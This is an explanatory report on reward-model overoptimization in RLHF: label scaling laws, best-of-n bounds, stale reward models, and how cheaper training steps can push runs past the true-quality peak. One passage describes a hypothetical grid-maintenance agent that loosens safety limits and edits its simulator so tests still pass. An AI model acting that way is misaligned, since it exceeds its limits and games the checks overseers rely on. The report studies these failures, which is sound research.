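To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model. They took 1,000 opening prompts from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They paired these off into 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the labeled comparisons, in a single pass.

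For testing, they used 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each and measured how the highest gold reward under best-of-n grew with M. They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, which reweights the stored responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, as in the ideal solution that DPO's derivation starts from. In some runs they added noise by sampling the 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them.

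Across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, a straight line in √log M fitted the maxima with an R² between 0.947 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The table compares this fit with three alternatives for four of those combinations.

| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
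| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it separates √log M from log M much less clearly. For the smallest proxy, the two fit equally well by the researchers' significance tests, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 labels. When scaled to meet at both ends of that range, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The choice hardly matters for planning, since both functions imply that each doubling of the labels brings a small and similar improvement.

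The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the result. The researchers raised M by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore measures the value of labels on new prompts, and extra labels on the same prompts might help less. Each fit also had a free slope and intercept, so it tested the shape of the law without estimating p. The fits also do not test whether the position of the peak moves with log(pM), as the rule for K requires.

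The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The formula still fitted, which suggests that it does not depend closely on the normal assumption. The experiments used no human labels and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so the law is untested in the setting where a developer would most want to use it.

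### Why real reward models produce a fall

Past the budget, the theoretical ceiling stays flat, but gold reward falls in most experiments because they use a different proxy. The proof that labels can deliver a gain defines a response's proxy reward as its expected gold reward given all the labels. Every policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, so optimization cannot raise one and lower the other. A response that nobody compared scores exactly μ, so optimization never favors it. Allowing more divergence only adds to the available policies, so the best one is at least as good as before, and gold reward can level off but not fall.

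Unlike the ideal proxy, a trained reward model doesn't discount high scores for unfamiliar responses. Suppose gold rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model scores familiar responses perfectly but adds an independent error with variance 9 to its scores for unfamiliar ones. A familiar response with a score of 2 then has an expected gold reward of 2, while an unfamiliar one with a score of 5 has an expected gold reward of 5 × 1/(1 + 9), or 0.5. The ideal proxy would rank the familiar response first, but the trained reward model ranks the unfamiliar one first. If unfamiliar responses are rare, a small search seldom includes one with an extreme score. A larger search includes them regularly, so the average gold reward of the top-scoring responses drops.

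Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound for best-of-n. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, and compare best-of-n with some better policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most

coverage / n + √(n × squared error)

Coverage measures how hard the better policy's responses are to find. If that policy always writes one particular response, and the reference policy writes it one time in ten, the coverage is 10. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

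With a coverage of 10 and a squared error of 0.0001, the sum is 1.03 at n = 10, about 0.19 at its lowest point near n = 160, and 1.00 at n = 10,000. These are upper limits, so a particular reward model may do much better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n loses about as much as the second term allows, so no sharper analysis could remove that term for all reward models.

This bound gives a more cautious rule than Aouad and colleagues do. The best n grows with the cube root of one over the squared error. If doubling the labels halved the squared error, the best n would rise by only 26%, whereas it could double with the ideal proxy. Huang and colleagues do not say how error depends on the number of labels, so the halving is an assumption, and probably an optimistic one for a large neural network.

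Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model's accuracy by squared error, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n picks. They instead use the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, and judge the result by win rate. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method that only samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. A large n is still harmful, because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, and so can multiply the weight of the reward model's mistakes by as much as n.

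Both papers also describe ways to restore the plateau. Huang and colleagues penalize a policy for making any response far more likely than the reference policy does, using a measure more sensitive to such extremes than KL divergence. In their tests on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method rose and then stayed roughly level. Sriraman and Block use a simpler method, picking at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples. If the fraction is 1%, a system that draws 10,000 samples picks from the best 100, and no response becomes much more than 100 times as likely, however many samples the system draws. If sampling gets cheaper, a team can draw more samples and locate the cutoff more precisely without adding pressure. The team still has to choose the fraction, and the right choice depends on the reward model's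 errors, which the team does not know.

### When the labels are stale

Best-of-n at least picks from the distribution that the labels describe, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy itself. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage that a stale reward model can do in that case. With all rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

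|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C√L

Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and C measures how far the current policy has moved from that distribution. If w is a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the training distribution, then C is the square root of the average of w² over the training distribution. If the policy hasn't moved, w is always 1, so C is also 1.

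The proof takes two steps. First, the average error under the current policy equals the average of w × error over the old data, because weighting the old data by w gives the current policy's distribution. Second, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of w × error is at most √(average of w²) × √(average of error²), and these two factors are C and √L.

For example, suppose that 1% of the responses in the training data flatter the user, and that the reward model overrates those by 0.5 and makes no other errors. Then L is 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.0025, and √L is 0.05, so the reward model looks accurate on this data. Now suppose that after training, the policy flatters the user half the time. Its average proxy reward is then too high by 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. C has risen to 5.03, which makes the bound 0.251, almost equal to the actual error.

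Huang and colleagues show that in their setting, whatever algorithm the team uses, some reward model with squared error L causes a loss of at least a quarter of C√L. A theorem can therefore guarantee a smaller loss than this only by assuming more about the reward model's errors.

For many kinds of drift, though, the bound soon becomes useless. If the training data follow a normal distribution and the policy shifts its mean by δ standard deviations, the KL divergence is δ²/2. The average of w² is exp(δ²), so C is exp(δ²/2), which equals exp(KL). When √L is 0.1, the bound on the average error is 0.27 at 1 nat, 0.74 at 2 nats, and 20 at the 5.3 nats of the earlier example. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1, and the bound gives no information once it reaches 1 at 2.3 nats.

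KL divergence alone does not determine C. For best-of-n with responses that almost never repeat, the average of w² is n²/(2n − 1), so C is about √(n/2). With √L at 0.1, the bound reaches 1 only at n = 200, where the KL divergence is 4.3 nats. Best-of-n spreads its changes more evenly than a shifted normal distribution does, and it never multiplies a probability by more than n. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore expose a reward model's errors to very different degrees, which is another reason not to compare methods by KL alone.

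Even where the bound is too loose to predict an error, it distinguishes two uses for new labels. More labels from the old distribution can lower L, and labels on what the policy writes now can lower C, as Tang and colleagues point out. Cheaper optimization lowers neither, and if it lengthens the run, it raises C without changing L. The reward model's validation score on old data then stays the same while its errors matter more. Tang and colleagues split C into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, so a team that adds new kinds of prompt without labelling them also raises C, even before the policy changes.

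In the normal example, extra labels of the old kind also extend the range slowly. To keep the bound below 1, the KL divergence must stay below half the logarithm of 1/L. If doubling the labels halves L, this limit rises by 0.35 nats. The growth is logarithmic, as in the law of Aouad and colleagues, but at half the rate and from a different argument. Tang and colleagues ran no experiments and derived no rule for the number of labels. A team cannot compute L from preference labels, because L depends on the true rewards.

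### When the fall becomes a catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine when strong optimization of a flawed objective leaves performance far below its starting point. They study agents whose objective scores outcomes in the world, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no information. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective with full knowledge of the world, as when a supremely capable robot rearranges its surroundings to maximize a meaningless score.

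Their first theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a fixed objective must contain if a perfect optimizer is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ D / a

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with probability slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. The number a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. Dividing by a makes the requirement enormous, because the designer fixes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to rank safe outcomes highly whichever outcomes those turn out to be.

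In an invented example with a threshold of 0.5 and a second coin of 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference label is a choice between two options and carries at most one bit, so 100,000 labels could supply less than a twentieth of that. The text that a model learns from before preference training also contains information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues guess that, for a coding agent that runs software in a company, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would need millions or billions of outcomes.

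One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent is dangerous because it is competent, since random edits to the code would have been unlikely to get past review. Fixing this one failure would leave countless others possible.

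The theorem's weakest assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that nothing learned about one applies to another. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes and assuming that learning generalizes perfectly within a group and not at all between groups. The same formula then holds, with *a* as the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *a* stays tiny because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. This step is doubtful, because if a group is as broad as "the grid keeps running and nobody is hurt", a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in it, so *a* is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends on how well a reward model can learn such broad categories, which the theorem does not address.

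The list model of Aouad and colleagues also assumes independent rewards, but it ends in a plateau because its reference policy is no better than a random relevant response. A policy that optimizes something meaningless therefore ends up no better or worse than it started. Marklund and colleagues assume that the starting point is far better than a typical outcome of misdirected optimization. Language models resemble their case in this respect, because a reference policy writes fluent and mostly sensible text, which is a tiny and unusually good part of all possible text. Moving away from it can make the output much worse.

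Marklund and colleagues also prove that weak optimization can help, a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the objective may contain, some objective within that limit, optimized with some positive level of pressure, does better than the starting point. This holds as long as some of the policies that are best without any information are sometimes better than others. The result is consistent with the measured curves, which rise before they fall, but it doesn't give the size of the right level of pressure or a way to find it.

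It is uncertain how far the catastrophe result applies to today's models. When a reward model scores a single chat answer, the outcome is the answer, and over-optimization mostly produces bad answers. The theorem fits more closely when a fixed reward covers long sequences of actions with effects outside the conversation. Even then, developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with frozen parameters, which does not necessarily pursue the training objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such frozen systems are safe.

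## Does a cheaper training step lead to a longer run?

Cheaper training lets the team with 100,000 labels take more steps against its reward model. Whether it does, and how the extra steps affect the model being trained, depends on where the saving comes from and what determines when the run stops.

Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, use a simple formula for progress in reinforcement learning:

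learning speed = effectiveness × throughput

Throughput is how much work the system completes per hour, and effectiveness is how much the policy learns from that work. With a fixed reward model, the policy partly learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so two methods with the same learning speed can produce models of different quality.

### Cheaper steps

Generating responses takes up most of a reinforcement learning step. When Iso and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics, it took 65 to 72% of the time. They sped it up with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (word fragments) and the policy checks them in one pass. A rejection rule keeps the output distribution identical to the policy's own. Generation ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, and whole steps ran 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast. Even if generation had taken no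 time, these steps would have been only 3 to 3.6 times as fast, because the other stages take as long as before. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a developer's report on a scientific model, gives a speedup of 1.7 times for its whole training pipeline.

Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose along the same curve with and without speculative decoding. The rewards were verifiable, so the experiment did not compare proxy and gold reward. But speculative decoding makes steps faster without changing the distribution of responses, so with a learned reward model, a given number of steps should also lead to the same average drift and gold reward with or without it.

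Asynchronous training saves time by having some chips generate new responses while others update the policy on responses from a slightly older version, so neither group has to wait. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Asynchronous RLHF* on summaries of Reddit posts, using a fixed reward model for training and a larger gold model as judge. They estimated drift from how improbable the policy's summaries were under the reference policy. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, asynchronous training was about 25% faster than synchronous training and ended at the same gold win rate and drift. With an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, it took 38% less time, and the chatbot won the same share of comparisons, 57.2%, with GPT-4o as judge.

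Training on older responses makes each step less effective. When PPO made up to 64 updates before generating new responses, the runs stayed on the same curve of win rate against drift but moved along it more slowly. Doubling the number of asynchronous steps may therefore produce less than twice the drift.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the policy's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Hugging Face's developer guide *LoRA Without Regret* reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA to match full fine-tuning in 2025 with about 67% of the compute. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA-based RLHF that equals or slightly beats full fine-tuning with far less memory, and a reasoning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that cost about $9. These comparisons concern final performance and don't establish that the two methods give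 the same gold reward at the same drift. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, so it could also alter the policy's path.

### Fewer steps, less drift or a better judge

Some methods need fewer training steps. Noukhovitch and colleagues mostly used online DPO, which applies DPO to two fresh responses per prompt, ranked by the reward model. When they generated four responses and trained on only the best and worst, the reward gap between the two roughly doubled, and half as many steps were enough. Combined with asynchronous training, this reached the same gold win rate 2.5 times as fast as ordinary training, but the policy drifted further. The extra drift shrank as models grew but was still visible at 2.8 billion parameters.

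Repeated updates on the same batch had a similar drawback. With the two smaller policies, two or three updates per batch gave a higher win rate for the same number of responses, but policies of every size drifted further to reach a given win rate. A team that judged these methods only by win rate and hours would miss the extra drift.

A faster method doesn't have to drift further. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) stored past responses in a shared buffer and used a training objective that can learn from them. On the same summarization task, they trained about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO. They measured drift by perplexity, where higher means further from the reference policy. With a 410-million-parameter policy, their method reached a gold win rate of 0.86 at a perplexity of 1.13, compared with 0.86 at 1.14 for PPO and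 0.85 at 1.13 for online DPO.

It is less clear whether the method also gets more gold reward for the same drift. Across many settings it did better than asynchronous online DPO at equal drift, but its advantage over PPO was tiny. Its win rate varied between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on how often it used recent responses, a far larger difference than any between the best methods.

There is clearer evidence for using a larger reward model. With a 410-million-parameter policy, Noukhovitch and colleagues reached the same win rate at lower drift when they enlarged the reward model, as Gao and colleagues had found in 2022. A larger reward model needs no new labels, but it takes more compute to run, and compute saved on scoring or elsewhere in the training step could cover that.

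In the timings from Iso and colleagues, one pass of the policy over the finished responses, to recompute their probabilities, took about 18 seconds of a 185-second step. A reward model of the same size that outputs a single score should take about as long. Speculative decoding saved 48 seconds, which is roughly enough time to replace a reward model of the policy's size with one about 3.7 times as large, if running time grows in proportion to size and the chips have enough memory. A reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict takes much longer, because it also has to write text.

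If the team spends its saving on a larger reward model, it trains for as many steps as before, but it could take more steps before true reward starts to fall. In the 2022 reinforcement learning runs, each doubling of the reward model's size lowered β by a similar amount, so each doubling moves the peak in true reward farther out by a larger factor than the last.

### What a longer run does to quality

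If the team instead uses its whole saving to run more steps, the distance d grows in proportion to the number of steps, according to the 2022 square law for runs without a KL penalty.

Let x be the length of a run as a multiple of the length at which gold reward peaks. At the peak, α − β log d equals β. At x times that distance, the bracket in the reinforcement learning law falls to β − β log x, while the distance in front of it is x times as large. Dividing by the gold reward at the peak leaves

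share of the peak gain = x(1 − log x)

with natural logarithms. Both α and β have dropped out, so the result doesn't depend on the reward model, although the position of the peak does.

The table shows the formula's results for three speedups. The 1.4x speedup is close to the one from speculative decoding, and the 5x speedup is close to the one Bartoldson and colleagues measured against asynchronous online DPO.

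| Length of the original run (peak = 1) | Share of peak gain | Run 1.4 times as long | Run twice as long | Run 5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 95% | 100% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 97% | 100% | 89% | −121% |
| 1 | 100% | 93% | 61% | −305% |

Doubling the run gains 15 points for a team that used to stop halfway to the peak, but loses 39 points for a team that used to stop at the peak. A run 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak erases the entire gain from training, and anything longer leaves the model worse than it was before training.

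The break-even point is where the gain is the same before and after lengthening the run. Doubling a run helps if the original was shorter than 68% of the peak length and hurts if it was longer. The threshold is 84% for a run made 1.4 times as long and 36% for one made five times as long. Small speedups are therefore fairly safe for a team that stops a little before the peak, but a fivefold speedup used entirely for more steps harms any team that was already more than about a third of the way there.

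This decline doesn't show up in the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, so a team that trains for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak true reward should see the proxy gain nearly double while the true gain falls by 39%.

These numbers combine two regularities from one synthetic setting, and the larger multiples extrapolate a long way. Five times the peak distance means 25 times the KL divergence, and nobody has checked the law that far out. The link between steps and drift is the weaker of the two regularities. It doesn't hold under a KL penalty, and PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift. If KL divergence grew in proportion to steps instead of their square, doubling a run from the peak would leave 92% of the gain, and the gain would not fall to zero until 7.4 times the peak length. Overshooting would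 still reduce the gain, but the size of the loss depends on how drift grows with steps, which a team has to measure in its own runs.

### What ends the run

A team with a fixed budget trains until the money runs out, so halving the cost of a step doubles the number of steps. This happens without anyone deciding that the policy should drift further.

A deadline limits training just as a budget does, but a method that saves time can cost more. In another experiment, Bartoldson and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write prompts that provoke toxic replies from a second model. The older method took 11.9 hours on one graphics processor. Theirs took 2.5 hours on 16, which is nearly five times as fast but uses 40 processor-hours, more than three times as many. On 16 processors, a team with a deadline could fit in much more training, but a team with a fixed budget would have to stop sooner. On four processors,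 the method took 1.7 hours, or 6.8 processor-hours, so it saved both time and money.

A KL target ends the run once the policy has drifted a chosen amount. With cheaper steps, the run reaches that target sooner and the team keeps the savings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls budgeting the policy's drift a central mitigation. The divergence that Aouad and colleagues derive from the number of labels would be one such target, and it doesn't depend on the price of a step. A strong KL penalty has a similar effect without an explicit stopping point.

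A KL target has two weaknesses. First, it fixes how far the policy drifts but not how good the policy is at that distance. A team that switches to a faster method with a worse trade-off between KL and gold reward, such as training on the best and worst of four responses, may therefore end with a lower gold reward at the same KL. Second, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that KL penalties and early stopping only cap the gain, because they work the same way whether the reward came from better responses or from exploiting an error. A cap in the wrong place can stop a useful run too early or let a harmful one continue.

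The remaining rule is to stop when a held-out evaluation stops improving. If the evaluation measures quality well, the run ends near the peak no matter how much compute each step takes. But if the evaluation is a second reward model trained on similar labels, it can share the first one's flaws, and then the run continues too long. Reducing the compute per run also puts more pressure on the evaluation, because a team can train 50 variants instead of five and keep the one that scores best, which is a form of best-of-n applied to whole policies instead of responses.

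A cheaper step automatically lengthens the run only if training stops when the money runs out, or at a deadline if the step is also quicker. If training stops at a KL target or based on a held-out evaluation, the run gets longer only if someone decides to loosen that rule.

### The rebound effect

Energy economists have long studied a similar problem. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises.

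The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Here the price is the compute each step takes. If η is constant and that compute halves, a team takes 2^η times as many steps and uses 2^(η − 1) times as much compute in total, so total compute rises only if η is above 1.

| Elasticity η | Steps | Compute | KL divergence under the square law |
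|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 8 |

Cheaper training steps increase pressure on a reward model under a much weaker condition than the one under which more efficient engines increase coal consumption. Coal consumption rises only if the extra demand outweighs the fuel saved by the better engine. Drift depends on the steps taken, regardless of their cost, so any elasticity above zero increases it. With η at 0.5, a developer's compute bill falls by 29% while its policies drift twice as far in nats. So a fall in post-training spending isn't evidence that pressure has fallen.

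The elasticity η depends on the stopping rule. It is 1 with a fixed money budget, and 0 with a KL target or a reliable held-out evaluation.

The analogy becomes weaker once extra use does harm. A household with a cheaper boiler may heat more rooms, but it won't heat them until they are unbearable, because it feels the temperature. Suppose a team can measure true quality equally well. Let V be the value it places on the gain at the peak, and C the cost of training that far. It then chooses x to maximize

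V × x(1 − log x) − C × x

The slope is −V log x − C, which is zero at

x = exp(−C/V)

If C is half of V, the team stops at 61% of the peak length and gets 91% of the possible gain. If the cost then halves, the team trains to 78% of the peak length and gets 97% of the gain, taking 28% more steps and spending 36% less. This rebound adds pressure, but x never exceeds 1 however cheap training becomes, so this team never trains past the peak.

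A team that treats proxy reward as true quality instead sees gains that grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If one more step is worth its cost, so is the next, and the team trains until its budget runs out. A harmful rebound therefore requires cheap steps and a team that either measures quality badly or habitually spends its whole budget.

Economists also count indirect rebound, as when a household spends its fuel savings on a flight. A developer that spends its savings on training a larger policy, or on training with unit tests, uses more compute but takes no extra steps against the old reward model.

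### Speed and ceiling

Much of the recent research on reinforcement learning compute asks how far performance will rise as spending grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to answer this for mathematics problems with known answers. They fitted the pass rate, meaning the share of sampled answers that are correct, to

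R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. When B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a run reaches 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times.

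The formula separates gains in efficiency from gains in the ceiling. A method that reduces the compute needed for each step lowers C_mid and reaches the same ceiling sooner. When Khatri and colleagues replaced an asynchronous set-up with one that left the chips idle less often, efficiency rose substantially and the ceiling hardly changed. Longer responses slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their baseline recipe, though it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined it with their other improvements.

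*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sorts design choices by the same distinction. It says that the quality of the verifier, which judges the answers, can move the ceiling, while the sampling and the number of responses mainly affect efficiency. In RLHF the reward model takes the verifier's place, so this classification agrees with the overoptimization experiments, where better reward models raised the peak.

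But the formula has no peak. It keeps rising towards A, which is reasonable if the reward checks for the right answer and researchers measure success the same way. Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their longest run, of 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours, followed the predicted curve to the end. With a learned reward model, a run of that length could have ended far past the peak. Even with a reward that checks answers, performance on other benchmarks stagnated in runs with small batches, while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept improving.

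The ceiling also can't be identified reliably without a run long enough to approach it, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which fits a simpler local law instead. The paper counts compute in arithmetic operations, while Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours. The unit affects how savings are measured, because speculative decoding saves time without saving arithmetic, so a law in operations would show no gain from it.

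Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with the simpler log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the sigmoid predicts. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that both formulas approximate the same training process over a limited range, which explains why a good early fit doesn't show which one will hold later.

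The choice between them affects how much a team should train when prices fall. If the score grows with the logarithm of compute, the value of one more step is inversely proportional to the steps already taken. A team that trains until this value falls to the price of a step will double its steps when the price halves, so its spending stays constant and η is 1. Under the sigmoid, a price cut lengthens the run less as the score nears its ceiling. With B at 2 and the run well past C_mid, halving the price lengthens the best run by only about 26%.

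With verifiable rewards, it makes sense to double the length of a run when training steps get cheaper. Doing the same with a fixed reward model can push the policy past the point where its actual quality peaks. Neither formula could have predicted the decline that follows, because both can only rise as compute grows.

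## What do AI developers do with cheaper post-training compute?

A developer that halves the cost of a training step can spend the saving on many things besides training longer against an old reward model. The limited public evidence on large developers suggests that they mostly do other things. Since late 2024 they have moved compute into post-training, meaning all training after a model's first training on text, and much of it has gone to reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers. They also spend far more on experiments than on the final training of released models. The public totals don't show how many steps they train against learned preference models.

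### From a hundredth of pretraining to most of the compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training. Researchers then worked out how to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it took very little extra compute by comparison.

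In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) calculates that if RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by 9%. If the two use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord expected that soon afterwards developers would no longer be able to scale up RL with little effect on total compute, because raising a score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% seemed to take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

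Making RL more efficient saves more when RL is a larger share of the training bill. Halving the price of an RL step saves about half a percent of the bill when RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, and a quarter of the bill when the two cost the same. Developers therefore had little reason to economize on RL in 2024 and a strong reason to do so a year later.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic together came to use far more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Pretraining fell from 67% of their compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. Everything else, including serving users, rose from 28% to 38%. The later quarters are estimates, and Lambert took the chart from a news site's account of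 it, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The starting ratio of pretraining to post-training, 13 to 1, is also much lower than Epoch AI's 100 to 1, probably because SemiAnalysis counts everything the labs run, including experiments, while Epoch AI counts only the training of individual models.

### What happened to one large saving

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a saving, though the figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it than to train its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Under the older approach, pretraining cost about $200 million and post-training about $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training achieved the same overall performance with only about $20 million of pretraining, which cut the total cost from about $202 million to $22 million.

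OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it didn't. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5, so OpenAI had no time to run the experiments and produce the good training data that post-training at that scale needed. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that affected the decision.

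Despite the saving, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This is weak evidence of a rebound effect, because a growing company under competitive pressure would probably have spent more anyway. But it does show that spending on the work leading up to a final run can rise even when the run itself gets cheaper.

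Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to take more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute for reasoning was growing tenfold every four months, a pace that could not last much more than a year before it dominated the budget. Evidence from Anthropic in late 2026 gives less support to the idea that savings go into ever larger runs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, some far fewer, and he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a later clarification that the figure includes post-training and RL. One reply to the post points out that because the statement covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest could have used more.

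### Experiments take most of the research budget

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong. The researchers estimated how much computation each released model's pretraining and post-training used, then converted that into a cost using a chip's speed, the share of that speed a run typically achieves, and the chip's hourly rental price.

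| Developer and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Amount spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Excluding its video models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes the cost of video research. The developers spent the rest of their budgets on smaller-scale trials, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. None of the three totals separates post-training from pretraining.

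For developers like these, reducing the compute needed for post-training mostly reduces the compute needed for experiments. As the previous section noted, choosing among many finished runs also puts pressure on the judge, but much less than choosing among the same number of sampled responses to each prompt. By the best-of-n formula, keeping the highest-scoring of 50 interchangeable runs amounts to at most 2.9 nats across all prompts combined, while sampling 50 responses and keeping the best can move the policy by up to 2.9 nats on each prompt. Selecting among runs puts more pressure on the judge when researchers repeat it, starting each round of experiments from the last winner.

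RL's share of compute also depends on the unit used to measure it. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining, because generating responses leaves much of the hardware idle. At 20% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $280 million on the chips they assume. At 5%, a plausible rate for RL, the same operations cost about $1.1 billion. If a developer spent equal amounts on pretraining at 20% and RL at 5%, RL would account for only a fifth of the operations. A lab can therefore use most of its chip time for RL while its models stay under a regulatory limit set in operations.

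### Which reward the extra steps optimize

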